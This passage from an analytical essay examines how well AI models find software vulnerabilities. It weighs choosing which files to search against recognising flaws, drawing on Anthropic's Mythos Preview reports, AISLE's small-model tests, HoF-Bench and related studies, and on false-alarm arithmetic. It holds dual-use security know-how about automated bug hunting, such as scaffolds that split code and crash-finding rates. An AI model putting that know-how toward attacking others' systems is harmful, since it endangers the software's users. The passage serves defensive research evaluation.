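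These results suggest that the models' analysis is weak, with two reservations. First, the scoring is strict, since a location has to be within five lines of the reference, and two competent analysts might list different steps for the same path. Second, the models tested were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3, which may be weaker at this than the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

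SEC-bench Pro tested a stronger model on harder software. It gave GPT-5.5 the source paths to examine and the type of flaw to look for, but the model still failed on 143 of the 344 vulnerabilities. It solved 77% of those in the Linux kernel, but only 48% in V8 and 44% in SpiderMonkey. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to reach the flaw. A program can call the kernel directly, whereas a script has to put the browser's JavaScript engine into an unusual internal state. In some of these failures, GPT-5.5 may therefore have identified the flaw but been unable to build an input to confirm it.

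Time also limited Claude Opus 4.6. It solved 31% of the tasks overall, but among those it finished within 90 minutes, it solved 91% of the Linux tasks and about 60% of the browser tasks. The tasks it finished were probably easier than the rest, so those percentages overstate what more time would achieve. Still, they show that an agent can fail because its analysis is slow, even when it has the right source paths. HoF-Bench tests what small models can find when they receive the right code.

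## What does the Claude Mythos Preview report show about ranking and analysis?

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used Mythos Preview to search open-source software for unknown vulnerabilities, and described the search in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on the day Anthropic announced the model. Claude both rated the files and analysed them, so the vulnerabilities it found don't show by themselves whether it was unusually good at rating or at analysis. They also published a more informative test, in which every model started from the same places.

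### How the search worked

Each agent worked in a container, an isolated environment with the program and its source code but no internet access. The agent received a one-paragraph instruction to find a vulnerability. It read code, guessed at possible flaws and ran the program to test its guesses. At the end, it reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a bug, with an input that demonstrated the bug.

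Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file. This let many agents work at once and made them less likely to find the same bug hundreds of times. To avoid running an agent on every file, they first had Claude rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file rated 1 had nothing that could be vulnerable, such as one that only defined constants. A file rated 5 might interpret raw data from the internet or handle logins. They then ran agents on the highest-rated files first and worked down the list.

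These ratings resemble the attack-surface maps that Theisen and colleagues built from crash records, because the top rating goes to code that outsiders can reach. The ratings are also coarse, so in a project with thousands of files, hundreds might share the top rating with no order among them.

After the search, another Mythos Preview agent read each bug report and judged whether the bug was real and important. This filtered out bugs that were real but would affect almost nobody.

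Carlini and colleagues say they used the ratings for efficiency. They don't report a search without them, or one that took files at random or by size, so an outsider can't tell how much the ratings helped. They also don't say how far down the list the agents got. If the agents eventually search every file, ranking saves time but doesn't help them find more bugs, whereas if they stop early, it determines which bugs they could find.

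The search of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, probably stopped before most files had an agent of their own, because it made about a thousand runs and OpenBSD has many thousands of source files. Some selection was therefore necessary, but a simple method would have been enough.

### Two old bugs in obvious places

The best-known find was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. Code that processes packets from unknown senders fits the description of a 5, and most security engineers would have chosen to examine it without a model's help.

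Recognising the flaw was much harder. The code failed to check one number in an incoming packet, an omission that was normally harmless. A second mistake could crash the machine, but only if that number was both below one limit and above another, which looks impossible. Extreme values could meet both conditions because they made the comparison overflow and give the wrong answer.

The other old bug was in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. It had been in the decoder for H.264, a popular video format, for 16 years. Researchers have fuzzed this kind of software heavily and written papers on how to do it, but Carlini and colleagues point out that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw.

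In both cases people had good reason to look at the right code, so the model's advantage was probably in analysis. But Carlini and colleagues picked these examples from thousands of finds because they were interesting. The rest may include many simple flaws in files that people had neglected.

### What the search cost

The OpenBSD search cost under $20,000, or less than $20 per run on average. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

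The gap between $50 and $20,000 overstates the cost of not knowing where to look. The $20,000 also paid for OpenBSD runs that produced several dozen more findings, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding. A second agent sent to the same file might also have missed the flaw. If an agent that starts with the right file recognises the flaw one time in ten, someone who already knows the file would still need ten runs on average, at a cost of up to $500. Without a success rate for repeated runs on that file, we can't tell whether the $50 run was lucky only in where it looked or also in recognising the flaw.

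### When every model starts in the same place

The projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service, come with entry points, which are short programs that pass inputs to one part of the software. Anthropic ran each of several models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand projects. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash from each run on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. The top levels mainly reflect skill at exploiting a flaw, so the bottom two are the better measure of skill at finding one.

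Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 each reached the lowest level in 150 to 175 runs and the second level in about 100, for a total of 250 to 275 crashes each, or nearly 4% of runs. Mythos Preview had 595 crashes at those two levels, or 8.5% of runs, more than twice as many. If the 150 to 175 runs already include the second-level crashes, Mythos Preview had three to four times as many.

File ranking can't explain this gap, because all the models had the same starting points. The numbers are also too large for the gap to be due to chance.

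The test still doesn't completely isolate analysis. An entry point can lead into code spread over many files, and each agent chose what to read next, so Mythos Preview may have chosen better. Each agent also had to build an input that crashed the program, so a model that recognised a flaw but couldn't trigger it got no credit. In the first section's formula, the score therefore combines recognition and confirmation with the remaining choices about where to look.

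The same number of runs may also have cost more for one model than for another. Carlini and colleagues don't report the cost per run for this test, and a model that worked longer on each entry point would have had more chances to find a bug. Several entry points can lead to the same bug, so the 595 crashes probably came from fewer than 595 bugs. These caveats don't make file ranking a more likely explanation, because people had already picked out the code that handles outside input, which is much of what the 1-to-5 ratings were for, and there was still a large gap between the models.

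### Later versions of the test

Anthropic later narrowed the test to about 830 entry points in 228 projects, all with known crashing inputs. The agent gets an entry point and no other clue about the flaw. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 gives the June results, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 adds the September results. The June card also gives scores on CyberGym, where the agent gets a short description of a recorded flaw.

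| Model | Any crash, entry point only | Any crash, with description | Recorded flaw, with description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 61.5% | 95.7% | 78.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 76.7% | 97.1% | 83.1% |
| Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 99.4% | 83.8% |
| Opus 5 | 79.4% | – | – |
| Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | – | – |

Mythos Preview led Opus 4.8 by 15 points when the agents had only an entry point, but by less than two points in causing any crash when they had a description. Opus 4.8 may have been worse mainly at working out where to look and what to look for, both of which the description supplied. But both models scored close to 100% with a description, which left little room for a gap, and the two tests used different sets of flaws.

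The three newest models score too closely on entry points alone to separate, since chance can easily move a score by a point or two. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as roughly equivalent to Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at identifying vulnerabilities, although it is better at exploiting them. Opus 5 is generally available, so restricting access to Mythos 5.1 withholds little of the skill of identifying vulnerabilities. If Mythos 5.1 finds more vulnerabilities than Opus 5 in whole projects, the difference would have to come from something the test leaves out, such as choosing files or recognising harder flaws.

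The system cards don't say who found the known crashing inputs. If earlier Claude models did, the test over-represents bugs that Claude can find, and the scores are too high.

Neither card compares a search that uses file ratings with one that doesn't, but Anthropic has kept building tools for choosing where to look. *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, describes a tool, offered to customers' security teams, that maps a codebase, identifies likely targets and sets the order of the model's work. Anthropic presumably finds this useful, but the update gives no measurement of how much it helps.

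### What human reviewers confirmed

By 22 May, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate findings from more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic had reported vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 projects, according to the dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). Some coverage gives 281 as the number of projects that the candidate findings came from.

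Anthropic (2026) updates these counts on its dashboard. The November figures cover other Claude models as well as Mythos Preview.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate findings | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

A confirmation rate above 90% is far higher than the precision of the old defect predictors, which was under 5% on Firefox and Linux. But Echo, the company that compiled the May figures, warns that the reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*.

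Anthropic's numbers support Echo. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the May candidates (27%) as high or critical severity. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these, equal to about nine-tenths of the 1,900 reviews, so they had reviewed very few of the lower-rated candidates.

The definitions are also generous. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the confirmed findings include duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

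The kind of bug also affects the confirmation rate. Carlini and colleagues looked mainly for memory errors, which a tool called AddressSanitizer detects very reliably when the program runs. A high confirmation rate is not unique to Mythos Preview. All 112 Firefox bugs that Anthropic found with the older Opus 4.6 and sent to Mozilla proved to be real.

The model's severity ratings were less reliable. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that human experts agreed exactly with Claude's rating on 89% of 198 reports. In the larger May sample, 1,587 of the 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical were real, but only 1,094 of those, just over two thirds, deserved that rating.

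Help Net Security also compared the model's ratings with later assessments for 27 findings that had CVEs. The model had overstated the severity of 13, and only one of the eight it had rated critical kept that rating. It rated a flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. This kind of fact depends on how people deploy the software, so it is hard to learn by reading the code.

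Outside firms had reviewed 8% of the candidates by May and 17% by November. Anthropic calls this human review the rate-limiting step. Checking reports has therefore become a more pressing problem for Anthropic than choosing which files to search, because searching more files would mostly add to the candidates awaiting review. Anthropic also reports that some maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

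None of these counts measures what the search missed. If the ranking put a vulnerable file too low on the list for any agent to reach it, the confirmation rate would be the same.

### What partners learned about the scaffold

The most detailed account from a partner is Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own repositories. It had earlier tried asking a general coding agent to find vulnerabilities in a repository. The agent produced findings but covered very little of the code. Cloudflare estimates that one session on a 100,000-line repository usefully covers perhaps a tenth of a percent of it before the model's context window fills up. The figure is a rough impression rather than a measurement, but such low coverage explains why Cloudflare built a scaffold to divide the work.

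In this scaffold, agents first map the repository and list narrow tasks, each pairing one type of attack with one part of the code. About fifty agents work on these tasks at once. Another agent then tries to disprove each finding, and further agents check whether an attacker's input could reach the flaws found in shared code. Cloudflare considers this last check, which is a form of analysis, the most important stage.

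The scaffold also sends agents back to areas they have covered poorly, because the model tended to drift towards types of attack that had already worked. So Mythos Preview was not fully reliable at choosing where to look next, at least in Cloudflare's experience.

Narrow tasks gave better findings than a general request. But when a task names both the place to look and the type of flaw, we can't tell which of the two helped, as with the hints in the previous section.

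Other frontier models that Cloudflare ran in the same scaffold found "a fair number of the same underlying bugs". They fell short mainly at combining several bugs into one attack. This suggests that, once a scaffold has divided up the code, the models differ less at finding individual flaws than at combining them. Cloudflare gives no counts, so "a fair number" could mean a quarter of the bugs or most of them.

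Mozilla's results suggest a much bigger difference between models, though the comparison was not controlled. Anthropic reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The amount of searching may have changed along with the model.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) raises this objection to the partners' results in general. Project Glasswing gave the partners up to $100 million in free credits for using the model, so some of the extra finds may come from extra spending, and the partners have a reason to judge the model favourably. Epoch AI concludes that it is unclear whether Mythos Preview finds more vulnerabilities than other models on a fixed budget, and that its main strengths are probably raising fewer false alarms and prioritising its finds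 better. It also cites AISLE, a start-up whose tests of small models are covered in the next section. The entry-point comparison addresses part of the objection, because each model had the same number of runs, though perhaps not the same budget.

The least impressive result came from curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data. Its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview, which found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier AI systems were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. Alternatively, curl may have had very few vulnerabilities left, in which case neither better ranking nor better analysis could have found many more.

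## What do small models find when handed the right code?

AISLE, the start-up whose results Epoch AI cited, sells an AI system that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial reason to argue that customers don't need Mythos Preview. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, AISLE published Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, which describes how small, cheap models did on flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

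### Two flaws and eight models

Fort, AISLE's founder, extracted the vulnerable function from each program and sent it to eight models with a little context about what the code did. The models had no tools and couldn't run any code. Because they were given the vulnerable function, the chance of examining the vulnerable code in the first section's formula was 1, and the test measured only whether a model recognised the flaw.

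One flaw was a 17-year-old overflow in the operating system FreeBSD that let a remote attacker take over a machine. It was caused by an unchecked message length, like the classic example in the first section. All eight models found it. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, where a model has to connect the missing check, the overflowing comparison and the crash. GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to recover the full reasoning. Kimi K2 got most of it. Qwen3 32B had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly but described the OpenBSD code as "robust to such scenarios".

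Fort concludes that the advantage in AI security comes from the system around the model. The FreeBSD result shows that one of Anthropic's best-known finds took little analysis once somebody had the right function. But Anthropic had called that flaw relatively straightforward and the OpenBSD flaw quite subtle, and most of the small models failed on the OpenBSD flaw.

### The same function after the fix

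A reader, Chase Brower, then gave GPT-OSS-20b the patched FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort responded by running the patched and unpatched versions through the models three times each. Six models completed every run. The last column gives AISLE's own grades from the OpenBSD test.

| Model | Flagged the vulnerable version | Cleared the fixed version | OpenBSD reasoning |
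|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | D |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | B− |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | C |

Altogether, the models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs and the fixed version in 12 of 18. In the false alarms, they most often argued that a negative length could get past the new check, but the program stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

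A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have flagged the vulnerable version 18 times out of 18. Unlike such a program, the models explained the overflow, and most worked out how much space was left. But several then explained a nonexistent flaw just as confidently.

False alarms swamp the real finds when vulnerable code is rare, as in the first section's example. If *p* is the share of functions that are vulnerable, *r* is recall and *s* is specificity, then

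precision = r × p / [r × p + (1 − s) × (1 − p)]

Two other studies tested models on both vulnerable and fixed functions or samples. *SBVUL* (2026) used 200 vulnerable functions and their patched versions, and asked models to point to the statements responsible for the vulnerability. *Recall Without Discrimination* (2026) tested a detector made of several language-model agents. The last column applies the formula to code in which 3% of functions are vulnerable.

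| Test | Vulnerable code flagged | Fixed code flagged | Precision at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE's six models, FreeBSD function | 100% | 67% | 4% |
| *SBVUL* with Claude Opus 5.5 | 94% | 54% | 5% |
| *Recall Without Discrimination* | 82% | 84% | 3% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 3% |

The multi-agent detector flagged fixed code slightly more often than vulnerable code, so its 82% recall is not evidence that it could tell the two apart. Opus 5.5 is much stronger than any of AISLE's eight models, but a developer using it this way would still have to inspect about 20 flagged functions to find each vulnerable one.

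Precision in everyday use would probably be higher than these figures. A freshly fixed function is about the hardest safe code to recognise as safe, because it still contains the dangerous operation and differs from the vulnerable version only in having a check. Most functions in a program look nothing like a vulnerability, so a model should recognise them as safe more easily.

A model can reach the correct verdict through bad reasoning. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on vulnerable and patched versions of the same code, and fewer than 30% of their responses contained correct reasoning about both versions. GPT-4.1 did far better on the pairs in *TREAT*, but *TREAT* checked labels rather than reasoning and used different code.

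Fort also reports a simpler test of specificity, in which more than 25 models had to notice that a short Java program discards a user's text, though it looks as if it passes the text into a database query. Fort describes the results as close to "inverse scaling", with small open models beating large frontier ones. I don't think the full results support that. Among Anthropic's models, every version of Haiku failed and Opus 4.6 passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed all three of its tries, while the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash failed all three. GPT-OSS-20b did beat the larger GPT-OSS-120b, but that is one pair of models on one snippet, which was probably in many models' training data.

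Fort argues that the scaffold should filter out the false alarms. A week later, in *System Over Model*, Fort tested this with a simple scanner that writes a briefing on a file, looks for flaws and then reviews each finding several times. The models now received the whole FreeBSD file of 1,653 lines. The three models that had also been in the earlier test together found the flaw in six of nine runs, down from nine of nine, and cleared the fixed version in eight of nine, up from five.

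So the scaffold improved specificity but lowered recall somewhat, which is usually a good trade-off. However, the numbers are tiny, and a run on the fixed file seems to have counted as correct if it reported nothing related to this flaw. False alarms about the rest of the file would not have been counted.

An independent rerun suggests there were many false positives. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar gave the vulnerable and fixed code to five configurations of small local models, and four told the two apart. But when Gemma 4 31B scanned about 50 files with AISLE's scanner, 30 findings passed the review stage. clearbluejar read all 30 and judged one to be a real defect. It was not the known flaw, which the model missed in that run but found in all 17 repeats on the file alone. One run is therefore not enough to show what a small model can or can't find.

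### Did isolating the function do the hard part?

Many readers objected that Fort had done the models' work for them. A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* contrasted finding a needle in a haystack with telling a needle from a single straw. The essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* adds that the OpenBSD prompt contained a hint, an instruction to consider how the comparisons behave when sequence numbers wrap around. That overflow is central to the flaw.

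Fort conceded part of this in the original article, calling the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. The reply is that a well-designed scaffold narrows the code down anyway, and that both AISLE's system and Anthropic's do so. This fairly describes how Anthropic's procedure handled files, since each agent was told to focus on one, but no agent received a specific function to examine or a hint about overflow.

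Semgrep, which sells the static bug finder that appeared in VLoc Bench, tested how much isolating the vulnerable code helped. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes eight runs of each model on the same two flaws without AISLE's hints, once with the whole file and once with only the vulnerable function. The table counts FreeBSD runs whose main finding was the right function, and OpenBSD runs that also explained all three parts of the flaw.

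| Model | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 1 of 8 |

Semgrep's headline is that none of the models find these flaws without "extremely revealing hints". That undersells its own FreeBSD results, where the three frontier models went from 2 runs in 24 to 24 in 24 with no hint except the function itself. For a simple flaw, then, picking the function out of the file was nearly everything. (The whole-file scores are strict. Opus 4.6 got to the right function in seven of eight runs, but only after naming something else first.)

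In the OpenBSD case, by contrast, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus usually explained two of the three parts when given the isolated function, and the part they missed appears to have been the wraparound, which AISLE's prompt had supplied. AISLE's OpenBSD test therefore gave models part of the analysis as well as the location, but AISLE's reply about scaffolds covers only the location. A scaffold could attach the same hint to every function it sends, but it would need many other hints for other kinds of flaw, and each one would tend to cause more false alarms.

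There is good evidence that a scaffold can narrow the search within a file. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, frontier models that anyone can buy access to. Vidoc, which sells a security product, chose the file. The model then planned how to split it, and a separate agent examined each piece. In the FreeBSD file, the vulnerable function was piece 30 of 42. Each model had three runs per flaw.

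| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Botan (certificate checking) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| OpenBSD | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| FFmpeg | partial | partial |
| wolfSSL (certificate checking) | partial | partial |

Opus 4.6 never ranked the FreeBSD flaw first when Semgrep gave it the whole file, but it found the flaw every time when a program gave it the file one piece at a time. Nobody had to know which piece mattered, which supports AISLE on that point. However, scanning one file cost less than $30, and Vidoc Security doesn't say how many false alarms the other 41 pieces produced.

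The partial results fell short because the models analysed the code incorrectly. In the closest run on wolfSSL, an encryption library, the model found where a check was missing but misidentified what the check was for. It reported a mismatch in lengths, but the real problem was that the library could accept an unsuitable algorithm for a given key.

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) got worse results with six flaws linked to Mythos Preview. Each model was told which file was vulnerable. GPT-5.5 found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts and an FFmpeg flaw in two of three. Claude Opus 4.7 found only the FreeBSD flaw, and only once. Kimi K2 submitted many candidate findings, all of them wrong. In AISLE's test, a model of that name had spotted the FreeBSD flaw every time. None of the three models found the other four flaws, so being told the right file was far from enough.

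In the comments under the LessWrong essay, Fort has since called the original tests "toy experiments with tiny models" and pointed to the real vulnerabilities AISLE has found. After Mythos Preview had searched curl and the maintainers had fixed what it found, AISLE's system searched the fixed version and found six more vulnerabilities that received CVEs. This is evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview found so little in curl because little was left. The result is weak evidence about small models, because AISLE's production system has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and the two searches may have differed a lot in effort.

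### HoF-Bench

In AISLE's next, much larger test, *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 CVEs that the company's system had found in eight open-source projects, including curl and the encryption library OpenSSL. For each CVE, they gave a model one to seven target files, including the main vulnerable file, with a median total of 911 lines. They call this "a substantial localization oracle". They didn't give the model the CVE's description or tell it the kind of flaw, so it had fewer clues than the models in AISLE's first OpenBSD test.

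Ten small or cheap models each made four passes over every task in the same scaffold. Another model judged the reports. A report counted only if it identified the same code path, cause, attack condition and impact as the CVE.

The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, rediscovered 65 of the 95 vulnerabilities (68%) over its four passes. GPT-OSS-20b found 40. Luck played a large part, since in 62% of the cases where a model found a vulnerability, it did so in only some of its four passes. The models also missed different vulnerabilities. All ten together found 85, and one pass from each of the four best would be expected to find 68, slightly more than the 65 GPT-5.6 luna found in four passes.

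The programming language made a big difference. The table shows results for runs in which the scaffold first wrote a short briefing on the code.

| Language | CVEs | Median model found | Best model found | Missed by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript | 24 | 19.5 | 24 | 0 |
| PHP | 26 | 16.5 | 19 | 2 |
| C | 45 | 14 | 28 | 9 |

Nine of the eleven CVEs that every model missed were in C. The kind of flaw doesn't explain this, because the gap also appears among flaws in permissions and logins, which occurred in all three languages. An average of 8.1 models found each JavaScript CVE of this kind, and 3.0 found each C one. Simecek and colleagues suspect that in web applications the evidence is usually visible in the target files, while in C it often depends on state built up across many function calls elsewhere. If so, naming the vulnerable file doesn't give the model everything it needs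 to read. Operating systems and encryption libraries are mostly in C, so the C median of 31% is a better guide to the code in the Mythos debate than the overall score.

The choice of CVEs also favours AISLE's approach. AISLE's own system had found every one of them, so the benchmark leaves out flaws that system can't find, which may be the ones that need a stronger model. No frontier model was tested as a detector, so the 68% can't be compared with what Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5 would have scored on the same files. Simecek and colleagues disclose that they all worked for or with AISLE, and they released the data for others to check.

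HoF-Bench also measures only recall, because every task contains a known flaw. With the briefing, the models reported about four distinct findings for each CVE they rediscovered, which Simecek and colleagues consider few enough for people to review. But that ratio assumes somebody has already picked out the vulnerable files. Going by their totals, a model averaged about 1.7 findings per task that didn't match the known flaw. If it did the same on files without flaws, and one group of files in fifty held such a flaw, reviewers would face about 150 findings for each real one. Nobody checked the unmatched findings, so some may be genuine flaws, and files without flaws may well produce fewer findings.

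### What happens when the model gets more code

In HoF-Bench, CVEs in longer files were harder to rediscover, with a correlation of −0.47 between the amount of source code and success. That may be because longer files contain harder flaws. An experiment from May 2025 avoids this problem by varying the amount of code around the same flaw.

*How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes a test using a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand in the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The kernel can keep using a piece of memory after releasing it. Heelan gave OpenAI's o3 about 3,300 lines containing everything needed to understand the flaw, and told it to look for that type of mistake. o3 found the flaw in 8 of 100 runs and made 28 false reports. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found it in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none.

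Heelan then supplied about 12,000 lines, covering all the commands that this part of the kernel handles. Detection fell to 1 run in 100. A gap that wide between two sets of 100 runs would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Both inputs included the vulnerable code, so the extra 8,700 lines seem to have made the model less likely to find the vulnerability.

The larger input also contained a similar flaw that Heelan hadn't known about, which o3 reported (CVE-2025-37899). A run that reported only this new flaw counted as a miss for the old one, so the drop from 8 to 1 somewhat overstates how much worse the model's analysis became. With only the smaller, carefully chosen input, o3 could not have found the new flaw.

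Today's models handle 12,000 lines much more easily, but the arithmetic explains why so many scaffolds cut code into pieces. Four pieces of 3,300 lines contain about as much code to read as one of 12,000, and o3 was eight times as likely to find the known flaw when given the right piece as when given all 12,000 lines. In a search for unknown flaws, the pieces would have to overlap, which adds more code to read, and a piece with a flaw would have to contain all the code that the flaw depends on. Heelan could ensure this only because the flaw was already known.

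## Can scanning every file replace choosing where to look?

If models do better on small pieces of code, a searcher could cut up a whole program and have a cheap model read every piece, without choosing where to look. Fort made this argument in April 2026 for nano-analyzer, the simple scanner that AISLE had tested on one FreeBSD file. Fort argued that discovery depends on both a model's intelligence per token and the number of tokens the money buys, so enough cheap reading can make up for weaker reasoning. In the first section's formula, the chance of examining each vulnerable place rises to 1, in exchange for a lower chance of recognising the flaw.

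Low prices make it possible to scan every file. FreeBSD's kernel has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. GPT-5.4 nano cost $0.20 per million input tokens, so reading the kernel once, at roughly ten tokens per line, would cost about $15. Mythos Preview's runs on OpenBSD cost up to $20 each on average, so a separate run for each of 35,000 files at that price would cost up to $700,000. Few searchers can afford to examine every file in that much depth.

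The usual reply is that scanning every file produces a long list of candidate findings, so somebody has to choose which findings to check instead of which files to scan.

### The scan of the FreeBSD kernel

Fort ran nano-analyzer on the whole kernel for ten hours, leaving out only very large files and those unlikely to contain code. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review, which was also done by a tiny model. Fort warns that this review let through false findings and rejected real bugs. Fort then sorted the remaining findings by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 more closely with the help of coding assistants.

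Fort says "a number of these" were real bugs but gives no count, so the precision is unknown. Two were in the same file as the flaw Mythos Preview had found. Macklem (2026), who maintains FreeBSD's network file system, replied to Fort's report on a FreeBSD mailing list. Macklem accepted a fix for the first bug but didn't think it was serious. Macklem planned to look at the second later, and it also seemed unlikely to cause serious trouble. The most interesting find was a roughly 26-year-old memory error in networking code. FreeBSD was still assessing its severity in April. AISLE's *How Specialized AI Systems Beat Frontier Models at Cybersecurity* later reported that maintainers had confirmed and patched it.

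So a very cheap model can find real, unknown bugs without anyone telling it where to look. There is less evidence that it finds the dangerous ones. AISLE's later page also says the full kernel scan reproduced the Mythos flaw, but Fort's original article reports that result from tests on the one file. Fort argues that a full scan would give the same result because the scanner reads each file separately. A full scan would be just as likely to detect the flaw, but nobody would look at it unless it ranked among the top 30 to 40 of several hundred findings.

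FreeBSD also credited AISLE with three vulnerabilities that month. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort attributes them to the company's "AI system" and doesn't mention nano-analyzer.

Fort says the models cost under $100 in total for this scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the benchmark tests. That figure excludes the maintainers' time and the time people spent checking findings, demonstrating the bugs and reporting them. Fort's list of what the figure covers doesn't mention the coding assistants either. Checking the rest of the several hundred findings would have cost much more.

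AISLE warns in the scanner's documentation, *Nano-analyzer*, that the scanner can miss whole classes of vulnerability, including logic bugs, race conditions, cryptographic mistakes and ways around a login. It will also probably miss flaws that depend on several files. When Fort tried it on 15 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that AISLE had found earlier, it detected only a handful reliably.

### Choosing among findings

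Carlini had the same problem with a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes a talk in which he explained how the model had searched the Linux kernel, focusing on each source file in turn. Lynch could trace five vulnerabilities that Carlini had fixed or reported. Carlini had several hundred more crashes that the maintainers hadn't seen, "because I haven't had time to check them".

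Choosing among findings is still easier in one way than choosing among files, because each finding comes with an explanation, and a reviewer can sometimes dismiss the finding by checking a single claim. A file's rank may reflect only its length or how often people have changed it. Scanning every file and then choosing among the findings can therefore be worthwhile, provided the scanner's confidence is a good guide to which findings are real.

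The model's review of its own findings did not reliably recognise a real flaw in one of clearbluejar's tests. GPT-OSS-20b scanned about 50 FreeBSD files and produced 173 candidates, including the known Mythos flaw. The model judged that flaw valid in only one of three review rounds, so the scanner classed it among 47 uncertain findings and passed 21 others. When clearbluejar repeated the review, the flaw survived 11 times out of 14.

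The number of findings also varies. At the rate of clearbluejar's earlier run with Gemma 4 31B, FreeBSD's 35,000 files would produce about 21,000 findings, while Fort got hundreds. The files in clearbluejar's test handle requests from the network, so they may look riskier than most of the kernel, and GPT-5.4 nano may have been more selective.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a program has *N* files, of which *V* are vulnerable. If a scanner flags a share *r* of the vulnerable files for the right reason and a share *f* of the sound ones, then

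false alarms per real find = f × (N − V) / (r × V)

The numbers in this example are illustrative. The program has 35,000 files, and 20 of them are vulnerable. The scanner's recall is 30%, close to the HoF-Bench median for C code. That may be generous, because the models in that benchmark had four passes and were given the right files. The scanner flags 2% of the files without vulnerabilities, or about 700, which is consistent with Fort's "hundreds".

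A ranking could first select the top 10% of files, which would contain 70% of the vulnerable ones. This is realistic for some software, since Theisen's crash records did slightly better on Firefox.

| | All files, one pass | Top 10%, one pass | Top 10%, four passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| File readings | 35,000 | 3,500 | 14,000 |
| Vulnerable files included | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| Real finds | 6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
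| False alarms | 700 | 70 | up to 279 |
| False alarms per real find | 117 | 17 | up to 45 |

With one pass per file, the ranking cuts the false alarms per real find by a factor of seven, because it keeps 70% of the vulnerable files but only 10% of all files. It also excludes six vulnerable files, which further analysis of the files it keeps cannot recover.

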